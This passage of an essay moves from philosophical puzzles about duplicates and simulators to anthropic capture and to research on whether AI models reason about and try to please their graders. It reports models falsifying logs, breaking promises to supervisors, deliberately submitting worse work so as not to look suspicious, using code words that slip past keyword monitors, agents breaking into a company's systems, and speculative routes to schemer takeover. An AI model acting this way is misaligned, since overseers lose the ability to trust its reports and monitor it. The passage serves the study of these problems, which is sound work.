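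A more general principle could give the third claim independent support. Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, describes someone on a rollercoaster who can see the top of the loop ahead and knows that she will reach it. When she gets there, she learns "I am at the top now", but this should only change her mind about where she is. Bradley argues that the same is true of Al. He knew beforehand that he would become unsure who he was, so the change shouldn't affect his credence in heads. However, this principle also leads Bradley to be a halfer about Sleeping Beauty. Elga is a thirder, so he can't defend his third claim this way.

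### Ignorance and known odds

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between "risky" and "uncertain" propositions. Where a roulette ball will land is risky, because a player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, because nobody has a comparable basis for a precise probability. Weatherson thinks Elga treats Al's identity as risky when it is uncertain. Al has no evidence either way, and Weatherson objects to turning that ignorance into a probability of 1/2.

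He suggests representing Al's opinion by a range of probabilities instead. Al's credence that he is the original might be the range from 0.2 to 0.8, with the same range for being the duplicate. This treats the two possibilities alike without assigning either a probability of 1/2.

Weatherson uses a horse race to explain what goes wrong in the coma case. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number in a six-horse race. Jane knows this, so her credence that he rolled a two is 1/6. Then she hears a party next door and realises that Mack has won. He rolled a two only if horse 2 won, and she knows nothing about horses, so her credence that he rolled a two becomes as vague as her credence that horse 2 won. Weatherson thinks Al's credence in heads could become vague in the same way, because it now depends on who he is. In Weatherson's view, having no reason to raise or lower that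 credence doesn't give Al a reason to keep it at 10%.

A defender of Elga can point out that Jane learned something about the world, namely that Mack's horse won, whereas Al learned something only about himself. If Bradley is right, that difference matters. Weatherson also mentions the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what she knows. On this view, if Dr. Evil knows he is on the moon, his evidence could rule out his being Dup, even though Dup would feel just as sure. Weatherson doesn't rest his case on this view, because Elga would reject it.

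His other main objection is that Indifference leads to paradoxes when the number of copies has no limit. In one of his stories, Dr. Evil is about to roll a fair die for Odysseus. If it lands on six, Dr. Evil will torture him. Otherwise Dr. Evil will let him go, make two duplicates who hear the same story, and roll again to decide whether to torture both of them or make two duplicates of each. He continues in this way, and in the unlikely event that he never rolls a six, he tortures everyone. Odysseus first thinks that his chance of being tortured is 1/6, because the next roll decides whether he is tortured. But if there is only ever one Odysseus, that one is tortured. If there are three, two are tortured, and if there are seven, four are. However many there are, more than half are tortured, so Indifference seems to give Odysseus a credence above 1/2 that he will be.

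Odysseus can avoid the contradiction by denying that a probability above 1/2 in every possible case must be above 1/2 overall. He can deny this only when there are infinitely many cases, and Weatherson finds the denial less plausible than giving up Indifference. Weatherson admits that the argument isn't conclusive. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had already given up the relevant rule of probability for other reasons.

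### How much Dr. Evil needs to believe

Dr. Evil can have a reason to surrender even if his credence that he is Dup isn't exactly 1/2. Suppose torture would be nine times as bad for him as giving up his bomb. By the break-even formula, he should surrender if his credence that he is Dup is above 1/10. Every credence in the range from 0.2 to 0.8 meets that condition, so he could agree with Weatherson and still surrender. But Weatherson also allows wider ranges, and a range that extended below 1/10 would no longer determine whether he should surrender.

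The threat also works only if he cares about what happens to himself, whichever of the two he is. If he only wants the bomb to go off, he should ignore the message and launch it, because nothing he does as Dup can affect the bomb and his choice matters only if he is Dr. Evil. By contrast, the argument for one-boxing with a simulating predictor required the simulated chooser to care about the real one.

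In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) goes further than Weatherson and argues that reason doesn't require any particular credence in cases like this. Suppose a woman wakes up without an alarm and wonders what time it is. Biological processes determined when she woke, and she can base her credence on what she knows about them. No process like that placed Dr. Evil in one of the two bodies. There are facts about Dr. Evil and facts about Dup, and Adlam thinks there is no further fact for his credence to track.

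She argues that when someone in his position places bets, his credence only reflects what he is trying to achieve. He will act as though his credence that he is the original were 1/2 if he wants the two of them to do as well as possible in total, and as though he were certain of it if he cares only about the original. On this view, neither attitude is a mistake. That is hard to accept from Dup's position, because the PDF will torture him if he acts as though he were certain that he is the original.

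### The brain race

Elga isn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion. If Indifference is right, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in the same subjective state as him, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. He would then be confident that he was one of them, so he should refuse to surrender. Remembering that he installed them wouldn't help, since the brains would remember it too. The PDF could respond by creating thousands of brains that it would torture for refusing, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions of his own.

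Suppose that n copies face torture if they refuse and m copies face it if they surrender. If torture costs T and the bomb is worth V to the real Dr. Evil, then under Indifference he should surrender when:

n × T > m × T + V

With one Dup and 300 brains in vats, Dr. Evil should refuse to surrender. Once there are many copies, the value of the bomb hardly affects his choice, which depends on which side has more copies. Elga writes that it makes him uncomfortable to think that the fate of the Earth should depend on this kind of race.

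Weatherson's ranges would avoid this problem. He requires only that if Dr. Evil takes seriously one way of distributing credence over the copies, he also takes seriously every way of reassigning those credences among them. Dr. Evil's credence that he is the original could therefore go as high as 0.9 even if there were a thousand copies, provided that his credence that he is any given copy could go as high. Adding copies would then not force him to change his mind, but his credences might give him no guidance, however many copies there were.

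### Anthropic capture

The PDF had already created Dup, and Dr. Evil knew that its message was true. A reasoner might instead act to please observers who don't exist yet and have sent her no message. This is the idea behind anthropic capture, which an EA Forum entry describes as a way of controlling an advanced AI. The AI thinks it might be in a simulation, so it tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. The entry cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

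The break-even formula implies that a large enough reward from the simulators could persuade an AI to stay under human control even if it thought it was probably not in a simulation.

The AI still needs some credence that it is simulated, and it can't get this from Indifference alone. A reasoner can use the principle to divide her credence among the copies in a world that contains them, but she also needs a credence that she lives in such a world. A thirder gives more weight than a halfer to worlds with many copies, but both have to start from some estimate of how likely anyone is to run the copies.

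Operators can copy an AI's exact state, as Neal pointed out, but they also have to reproduce whatever it sees. They can replay recorded inputs only until the copy does something the original didn't, and then they have to invent the world's responses. This might be easy for a short decision with few inputs, but if the AI reads the news and talks to thousands of people before it acts, they would have to fake a large part of the world.

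### Why anyone would carry out the threat

Developers who run copies of an AI before releasing it do so to find out how it behaves and to change it if they don't like what they find. This is ordinary testing by a grader that already exists.

A simulator that arrives after the original AI has acted can't change what the original did, and running and rewarding copies takes resources, so under CDT it has no reason to do so. It might still do so if it follows an ex ante policy, like the hitchhiker who pays. But the driver had met the hitchhiker, whereas the AI would have to forecast the behaviour of a simulator that doesn't exist yet and that it knows almost nothing about.

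If the AI can't make that forecast, its behaviour doesn't depend on what the simulator later does, so the simulator gains nothing from a policy of running copies. Anyone who wanted the AI to behave well would get the same benefit from its belief in simulators without running any copies. The AI may be able to work this out too. A developer could help by publicly promising to run the copies and then keeping the promise, because a reputation for doing so would give later AIs some evidence for their own forecasts.

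In 2010, a member of the forum LessWrong called Roko turned the idea into a threat, suggesting that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist and hadn't helped to create it, perhaps by punishing copies of them. The main objection is that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment, since it would already exist and couldn't make itself exist any sooner. A policy of punishing could benefit the AI only if people could foresee that policy in some detail and were willing to give in to it. The AI would therefore have no reason to threaten someone who refuses to give in to threats of this kind.

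### What the simulators would reward

The PDF could tell Dr. Evil what he had to do because it sent the same message to both him and his copy. A simulator in the future can't send a message to the original. It could give instructions to the copies, but they would then know that they were copies, and the original would carry on as before. The original has to guess what the simulator wants from evidence it already has.

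An AI could easily guess wrong about what its simulators would reward. Human simulators might reward it for cooperating with people, while others might be studying how AIs behave and reward nothing. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which is about AIs that seek reward or something close to it, considers simulators that would reward the opposite of cooperation. In a note that it labels speculative, it describes two ways in which such an AI might come to work towards a takeover. The AI might expect future AIs to seize power and reward it retroactively for having helped. Or, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has suggested, an AI that cares only about the near future might believe that it is already in a simulation, run by an AI that has taken over and wants to give it a reason to help. Redwood Research classes both kinds of AI as schemers, AIs that behave well in training only as a means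 to some further goal.

Whether a reward-seeking AI would respond to such distant rewards depends partly on which rewards it cares about. If it wants reward at any time, a reward many years later could tempt it, provided it expected someone to keep its records and run it again. If it wants reward only for its current task, a later reward would not tempt it, but a reward from simulators still could, because they would be grading the current task.

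The AI also has a usual grader, and it has far better evidence about what that grader rewards. Suppose its credence is 0.99 that its usual grader will score the task and 0.01 that a simulator will, and that no score can be higher than 1. When the two reward different acts, following the usual grader has an expected score of up to 0.99, and following the simulator up to 0.01. A distant grader can outweigh the usual one only if there is no limit to how much the AI can value a reward, or if the usual grader can't tell the two acts apart. The second possibility is more worrying because human oversight has already failed in those cases.

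If the AI takes simulators seriously, it faces Dr. Evil's brain race without knowing how many copies are on each side. It might reason that whoever ends up controlling the most computers will run the most copies, and so try to please whichever side it expects to win. Anthropic capture would restrain an AI that expected humans to stay in charge, but could encourage one that expected AIs to take over.

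How to count copies also matters more here than it did for Dr. Evil, who knew that Dup existed and needed only a modest credence that he was Dup. The case for anthropic capture often depends on simulated copies vastly outnumbering the single original. If Adlam is right that no credence over identical copies is rationally required, the AI doesn't have to conclude from their number that it is probably one of them. She thinks her argument may undermine reasoning about the simulation hypothesis for the same reason.

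### Simulators inside a simple prior

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that the Solomonoff prior, an influential model of ideal reasoning, could lead a reasoner to give simulators a great deal of weight without counting copies. A reasoner with this prior treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where its observations come from. It halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length, as in Pascal's mugging, and discards any program whose output doesn't match what it has observed.

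One program that fits a reasoner's observations would simulate the physics of the reasoner's universe and read off the data arriving at its sensors. Christiano worries about a rival program that simulates some other simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. This program reads its output from a place in that universe that the beings can learn to control. If they realise that reasoners elsewhere may use this kind of prior, they have a motive to influence those reasoners. They would choose a reasoner that makes important decisions and output exactly what its sensors receive. Then, at a crucial moment, they would output something false that leads it to do what they want.

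The rival program might be shorter, even though it sounds much more complicated. The straightforward program has to specify where in a vast universe the reasoner's sensors are, which takes many bits. The beings can work out which reasoner is worth deceiving, so the rival program doesn't need to contain that information. If it were 10 bits shorter overall, it would start with 1,024 times as much weight. Both programs make the same predictions until the crucial moment, so no observation before then could favour one over the other.

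It isn't clear that the rival program would be shorter. It has to specify where in the beings' universe to read its output, and the beings have to divide their efforts among all the reasoners they might want to influence. Beings in different universes would also want different things, and some of their false predictions would push a reasoner in opposite directions. A reasoner could remove part of the rival's advantage by giving extra weight from the start to programs that pick out important decision-makers, which would reduce the straightforward program's penalty for locating one.

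The Solomonoff prior is also impossible to compute, so no real reasoner uses it. Practical approximations could penalise programs that take a long time to run, and a program in which the inhabitants of one universe work out what is happening in another would take an extremely long time. This is a good reason to doubt that the problem affects present-day systems. The reason is weaker for a much more capable reasoner, which might infer what the beings would do without running the program.

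## What AI models believe about their graders

An AI model has better reason than most people to expect a grader. Developers train a language model to predict text, and then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model repeatedly attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and an automated grader scores each attempt, perhaps by running tests on the code. The training process then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that scored well.

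A model that expects a grader during this training is therefore right. It has a reason to act on that belief under both EDT and CDT, because its answer causes the score. "Belief" here means only that the model represents something as true and behaves accordingly, which doesn't require the model to be conscious.

The belief may carry over to ordinary use, where usually no score follows. During reinforcement learning the grader always exists, so the model never pays the cost of acting for an observer that isn't there, and its scores can't teach it to avoid that cost. It is like a passenger who has only ever ridden on buses with an inspector aboard. (Ordinary use isn't entirely free of observers, though. Developers monitor some of it, and could use records of it to train later models.)

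### Metagaming in o3's training

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked for signs of this belief in OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their study, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), appeared on OpenAI's alignment blog. They compared checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from different points in a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to make o3 more capable, before any safety training. They ran these checkpoints on tests for misbehaviour and on hard engineering tasks, and used an automated monitor to read the models' reasoning.

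An AI model is metagaming when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in front of it, much as a tabletop player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In one test, the model privately answers a survey that will help decide what it can do in a later deployment, and then must send a copy to a safety board. A late checkpoint reasoned that it could lie because the board couldn't check the copy, but then reasoned that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the two sets of answers.

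On the tests for misbehaviour, the share of attempts in which the model said it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stretch of training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so the model hadn't simply started saying this everywhere. Metagaming in the broader sense became more common on both kinds of task.

In a test called Log Falsification, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so the later checkpoints probably didn't mention oversight more often only because they wrote more. The model also didn't become significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked directly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think this may mean that training changed how inclined the model was to think about tests, not how well it could recognise them.

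How much the model talked about evaluation also depended on what was at stake. In one test, the model learns that a high score will stop OpenAI from deploying it, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. It talked about evaluation more and more in this version as training went on, but not in a version where a low score would block deployment. One explanation is that it thought about its evaluators mainly when it might want to deceive them.

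The model also came to talk more about reward, and it sometimes searched the computer system it was working in for a grader that it assumed was there. Searching isn't cheating in itself, but it is some evidence that the model's behaviour depended on what it found, because a search is only worth the effort if the result could change what the searcher does.

Searching for words like "test" and "grader" was not enough to monitor this kind of reasoning, because the model increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be overseeing it. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation, and mentioned it more often than OpenAI. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many transcripts themselves to notice this.

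### Right about the grader, wrong about the reward

A model can be right that a grader exists but wrong about which acts the grader rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a test in which the model should refuse dangerous instructions. The model may correctly work out that it is in a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. They don't say how often the model made this kind of mistake.

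In the survey test, the model considered an ever wider range of ideas about what its grader might reward, but its rate of misbehavior started high and ended about the same. A model that can't tell whether its grader rewards honesty or obedience faces two possible observers who reward opposite acts. Their incentives may largely cancel out, as with rival gods in Pascal's wager, and a small piece of remaining evidence can then determine what the model does.

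The misbehaviour also didn't seem malicious. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no cases of the model taking on a villainous persona, as some models do after training on bad behaviour, and it rarely succeeded in cheating its graders during this part of its training. They don't regard metagaming as harmful in itself, but they worry that a model could behave well only because it thinks someone is watching. They also couldn't explain why the model they studied misbehaved just by reading its reasoning.

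### After more training

OpenAI trained o3 further before releasing it, including on safety. The effect on metagaming was different in different tests:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misbehaviour, late checkpoint | Misbehaviour, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Doing badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
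| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The coding task tests whether the model will falsely claim to have done something impossible. Log Falsification pressures the model to falsify records to avoid a penalty, and the released model almost always behaved well on it and almost never mentioned oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for good reasons or just learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. Training a model not to mention graders wouldn't help them find out, because the model could keep reasoning about graders and get better at hiding it.

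Metagaming also occurs in real use, though rarely. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates aren't comparable, because they come from different models and a conversation can contain many turns. Both exclude any reasoning that the model didn't write down. The model never showed in the confirmed cases that it knew it was in real use.

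### An odd number

A model that thinks about a grader doesn't necessarily act on those thoughts, but a late checkpoint from the same o3 training run did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a random odd number, accompanied by a stray block of data that seemed to show a grader rewarding even numbers. The checkpoint reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

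The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, and a single answer like this could reflect confusion about which instruction to follow. Variants of the prompt make confusion less likely to be the whole explanation. Even when told clearly that following the hint would be wrong, the late checkpoint sometimes followed it. It also sometimes did so when told that people would review its reasoning whenever it followed the hint. In some of these cases, it had decided that the warning was a bluff.

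A model is reward-seeking when it conditions its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this from metagaming, because a model can think about a grader and then ignore it. They also distinguish it from reward hacking, which is getting a high score by a trick the developers didn't intend. For example, a model might always skip the hardest tests because that worked in training, without representing a grader at all.

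Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want. A model that aims to be honest and a model that aims for a high score will both tell the truth if the grader rewards truth. To tell them apart, someone has to make the grader reward something other than what the developers want, or at least make the model believe that it does.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

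The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives two reasons not to change a model's belief in the obvious way, by putting the new information in the prompt. The information is false and often absurd, so the model may not believe it. A capable model may also recognize that it is being tested and do whatever it thinks the tester wants. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between the grader and users as a test and wrote its code the way the users preferred.

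Højmark and colleagues instead trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, written as though the false claim were true. The documents described what the grader preferred but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model couldn't learn the behaviour by imitation.

Teaching the model one belief wasn't enough. Suppose that it learns that its grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and starts using them more. It might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies. One learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions and that users prefer for-loops, a longer way of doing the same thing. The other learned the reverse. They then measured:

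Grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a feature of the code, such as list comprehensions, and ¬f is its opposite. G is the grader, D is the other party, and the subscripts show what each prefers. If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the grader gap is 30 percentage points. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means that it sides with the other party. (To average over different features, the paper uses the difference in log-odds, log(rate / (1 − rate)). Without this, a feature that was already in 98% of programs could rise by only two points, however strongly the model responded.)

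The other party could be users, OpenAI's leadership or an imaginary European law. The law served as a control, since a model has little reason to follow it when writing code. The features were matters of style with no right answer, so that the model had no other strong reason to choose one over the other.

To test the method on models with known training targets, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. One was trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users on list comprehensions was 81 points.

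On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and loyalty to users was the least successfully trained of the loyalties. They may be right, because the training did move the model towards users compared with the original. But the result suggests that the method gives better evidence about whether a model has changed than about whom it ultimately tries to please.

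### Siding with the grader

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's training. They trained 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two opposite beliefs, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gap changed comparatively little for pairs that didn't include the grader.

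That comparison matters because later checkpoints might just have been better at absorbing documents, in which case they should also have become more responsive to what users, leadership and the law wanted. The increase was strong on short Python tasks, but smaller and less certain on some longer ones.

The most worrying result involves honesty instead of coding style. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it needs the tool to finish its task. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

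| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which would probably make it look trustworthy to anyone who saw only those results. In that version of the story, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so the model wasn't keeping its promise out of loyalty to its developers. The 87% figure was close to the rate at which the model broke its promise before reading any of the documents, as one would expect if it had assumed all along that finishing the task was what counted.

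Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in Log Falsification. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by changing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for list comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents didn't cover the tricks these models had learned, so learning to cheat seems to have taught them something more general about satisfying graders. The Kimi result is harder to interpret because the documents were all about OpenAI's graders and leadership, and Kimi is from another company.

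Reinforcement learning may have this effect because working out what the grader wants helps with nearly every task, whereas a trick for passing one kind of coding test helps only with that kind of test. Training that rewards high scores on many different tasks should therefore favour guessing what the grader wants. A model that guesses correctly gets a high score, so the training process has no way to penalise it for guessing.

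The evidence for an increase during ordinary training still comes from one training run of one model, which is no longer among the strongest, and mostly from short tasks. The documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. If the method found no grader gap in a new model, that could mean either that the model didn't seek reward or that the documents hadn't worked.

### What the model wants from the grader

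The grader gap doesn't show why the model sides with the grader. The model might value a high score for its own sake, or it might want one to keep training from changing it. Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward-seeking, since they lead to the same behaviour as long as a grader is there.

Redwood Research draws finer distinctions. An AI might want a high reward for its current task, or want the training process to reinforce each thing it does, or want its developers to deploy it, whatever reward it gets. If an AI wanted only reward for its current task, it would have nothing to gain by pleasing a grader once it became convinced that nobody would score that task, but an AI that wanted to be deployed could still have a reason to impress its developers. Redwood Research thinks that developers would probably notice a pure reward-seeker early, because they could offer it a reward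 for revealing itself, but that other kinds may be harder to catch.

### What models don't say

Developers can't always learn what a model thinks about graders by reading its reasoning, because the model may not write it down. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the two o3 checkpoints they examined mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without any stated reasoning about graders.

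They also cite findings from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes about its models. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor of the model's internal activity during reinforcement learning, which found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of the sampled attempts, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

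A model that is aware of a grader may not act on that awareness. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, the awareness researchers found in that model mostly looked like a passive belief that someone would grade its work. The model seemed to be acting to satisfy the grader only in some cases.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what models say about being tested with what their internal activity shows. In each of six models with published weights, they looked for a pattern of activity that distinguished talking to a real user from talking to an evaluator. They then checked whether the pattern could separate questions in an honesty test from real users' messages. At each model's best layer, the pattern scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

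Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions showed no sign that it thought it was being tested. Models were hardly more likely to mention a test on the questions that looked most test-like in their internal activity than on the others. The internal activity and the mentions of tests could still be connected, because when the researchers artificially pushed some models' internal activity towards "evaluator", those models talked about tests more.

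The pattern already appeared in models trained only to predict text, though later training made it clearer. A model can therefore learn that tests differ from real use without reinforcement learning. This fits the finding that o3 began to mention tests much more often without getting much better at recognising them. But test questions and real messages differ in style as well as purpose, so a model could separate them without knowing that someone would grade its answer.

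### Habit or pursuit

Some people think AI models choose flexibly, guided by beliefs about what a grader wants. Others think much of what looks like this is a collection of habits that once earned high scores and now persist whether or not they make sense. Similarly, a bus passenger might tap her travel card every morning because she thinks an inspector could board, or just out of habit, and on an ordinary day nobody could tell which. If the town made its buses free, she would stop tapping if inspectors had been her reason, but out of habit she might carry on for weeks.

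Many models repeat, seemingly out of habit, turns of phrase that users find irritating. When a user complains about one, the model may agree, explain perceptively why it doesn't work, and then use it again in the next paragraph. If the model were trying to please her, it would stop. More likely, an automated judge rewarded such phrases in nearly every context during training, so the model never had to consider whether they would work on a particular reader.

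This example doesn't settle whether the phrase is only a habit, because the model might still be trying to please the judge. The model can learn what a user dislikes from her complaint, but it may learn little about what the judge rewards. To show that the phrase is only a habit, someone would have to change the model's belief about the judge and find that the model kept using the phrase.

The experiments with invented documents come much closer to this test. A model with a fixed habit of writing list comprehensions would write them whatever it believed about the grader, so its grader gap would be zero. The late o3 checkpoint had a large gap, so some of its choices must have depended on its beliefs. Habit would also be a poor explanation of what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. That test had a real scorer,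 and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

People who emphasise habit can accept all this and still doubt that it happens in everyday use. When a programmer asks for advice on designing software, there is no answer key, and a model that kept looking for one would waste her time. Yet current models often give her useful advice. Perhaps they pursue a score only when a task resembles their training exercises, with a clear goal, a definite end and a result that a machine can check. Similarly, a former student might remember how to get high marks in an exam without looking for a secret marking scheme in her job.

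Researchers who emphasise pursuit reply that they never claimed models always cheat or exaggerate their success, but that models do so fairly often in ordinary programming, especially on long, unsupervised tasks. They also point out that many graders are themselves AI models applying a list of criteria, which may include good software design. A model trying to satisfy such a grader would also give good design advice, so that advice is weak evidence that the model has stopped thinking about graders.

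The two positions differ less than they seem to. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as something a model does in certain situations, not as a fixed trait. They expect that the same model might try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation and think about graders when a task resembles its training. The remaining dispute is about how common each kind of behaviour is in real use and how much the model's beliefs about graders influence it.

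Critics also object to the concept of metagaming itself. Whether a grader lies "outside the scenario" seems to depend on what the scenario's writer intended, which the model can't see. Someone who sets a task may be glad if the model considers what would count as doing it well. The line can be blurry in practice too. In one transcript that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published, the model had to say whether a piece of text was part of a process by which developers oversee it, and it could hardly answer without thinking about oversight.

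This is a fair objection to that example, but it is weaker in clearer cases. If a model decides not to break a rule because a monitor might notice, and nobody has mentioned a monitor, the model has assumed an observer without being prompted. Whether it would have followed the rule without that assumption matters more than the label.

Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5 suggest that the model was acting partly from habit and partly to satisfy a grader. When researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with graders, the model showed fewer of certain habits of style and presentation that they believed graders had encouraged, so those habits depended partly on some representation of a grader. But making the training tasks look more like real use changed some of the model's coding habits considerably while reducing its grader awareness only modestly, so something else must also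 have helped sustain those coding habits. The grader-related activity was also weaker in real use than in the training tasks where those habits were rewarded.

None of these experiments changed a model's belief about whether a grader exists. Where the invented documents described a grader, the two copies learned different things only about what it preferred. A more direct test would teach one copy of a model that a grader scores ordinary conversations, teach another that nothing scores them, and then give both the same everyday requests. If the copies behaved alike, habit would be the better explanation. If the copy that expected no grader stopped using the annoying phrases, or stopped keeping its promises, the belief in a grader must have been causing that behavior.

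## When the believed observer or test is not there

Outside training, an AI model that expects a grader may be acting for nobody, and the same can happen to anyone who acts for an observer. What a reasoner loses by this mistake, or by ignoring an observer that is real, depends on her reason for acting:

| Her reason | Example | Loss if the observer is absent and she acts for it | Loss if the observer is real and she ignores it |
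|---|---|---|---|
| Her choice is evidence of a prediction | One-boxing under EDT | $1,000 | $999,000 with a perfect predictor, by EDT's reckoning |
| She may be the simulation | One-boxing under CDT | $1,000 | $1,000,000 for the real person, if she is the simulation |
| She would have committed to a policy | Paying Omega | $100 | $10,000 whenever the coin lands heads |
| The stakes are high | Giving Pascal's mugger the wallet | One happy day | 1,000 quadrillion happy days |

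The losses from acting as though an absent observer were there are easier to agree on than the losses from ignoring a real one. If nobody predicted the choice, whatever is in the opaque box got there for some other reason, and a one-boxer gives up $1,000 whether the box holds a million or nothing. When the observer is real, a causalist still thinks that someone who ignores a statistical predictor loses nothing, and that someone who has already seen Omega's coin land tails saves $100 by refusing to pay.

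An evidentialist should take one box even if she strongly suspects that the predictor is a fraud. Let c be her credence that it works, with accuracy R, and suppose that otherwise the contents of the box have nothing to do with her choice. One-boxing is better when:

c × (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 > 1,000

If R is 0.8, she needs a credence of only 1/600.

She might also never discover her mistake. Someone who takes one box every year and always finds the million can't tell an accurate predictor from a host who fills every box. To find out, she would have to take both boxes at least once, which she thinks she shouldn't do. By contrast, an honest bus passenger can learn how often inspectors come, because they check people with tickets too.

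Neither mistake costs a simulated chooser anything if, as Neal worried, there is no real participant and no real money.

### Pictures of eyes

Psychologists have studied a mild version of this mistake by showing people a sign of an observer when nobody is watching. In *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) studied a university coffee room where 48 people could pay for their drinks through an honesty box. A notice at eye height listed the prices, and for ten weeks the banner above them alternated weekly between eyes looking at the reader and flowers, with a new photograph or picture each time. The room's layout made it unlikely that anyone would see someone not paying.

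The researchers divided each week's takings by the amount of milk used, a rough measure of how much people drank. The box collected 2.76 times as much per litre of milk in the weeks with eyes (£0.417) as in the weeks with flowers (£0.151; p = 0.011). Takings rose with every switch from flowers to eyes and fell with every switch back.

The result is striking, but it comes from ten weekly totals in one room, and nobody knows which people changed their behaviour. People also seem not to have paid for most drinks even when the eyes were up, because a litre of milk is enough for many cups and the 42 pence paid per litre was less than the price of one coffee.

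It is also unclear whether any of the drinkers believed they were being watched. Bateson and colleagues suggest that the eyes may have worked automatically and unconsciously, since the brain has cells that respond selectively to faces and eyes. A drinker who thought about it would have had no reason to raise her credence that somebody was watching, because a photograph on a cupboard is about as likely to be there whether or not anyone is watching. The eyes might just have reminded her that she owed 30 pence.

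Later reviews pooled many such experiments and reached different conclusions. Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, looked at whether people gave money and how much. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?*, looked at bad behaviour instead, expecting a more consistent effect because people are especially sensitive to threats. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How do eye cues affect behaviors?*, included both, along with others such as moral judgement.

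| Review | Outcome | Evidence | Effect of eyes or similar cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northover and colleagues | Amount given | 26 experiments, 2,732 people | No significant difference |
| Northover and colleagues | Whether people gave anything | 27 experiments, 19,512 people | No significant difference |
| Dear and colleagues | Antisocial behaviour | 15 experiments, 2,035 people | 35% lower risk |
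| Wang and colleagues | Whether people did something | 91 articles, 216 effect sizes (both outcomes together) | Log odds ratio of 0.231 |
| Wang and colleagues | How much they did it | as above | Hedges' g of 0.117 |

Wang and colleagues found small effects. A log odds ratio of 0.231 means that if half of people would do something without the eyes, about 56% would do it with them. A Hedges' g of 0.117 is a difference of a little over a tenth of a standard deviation.

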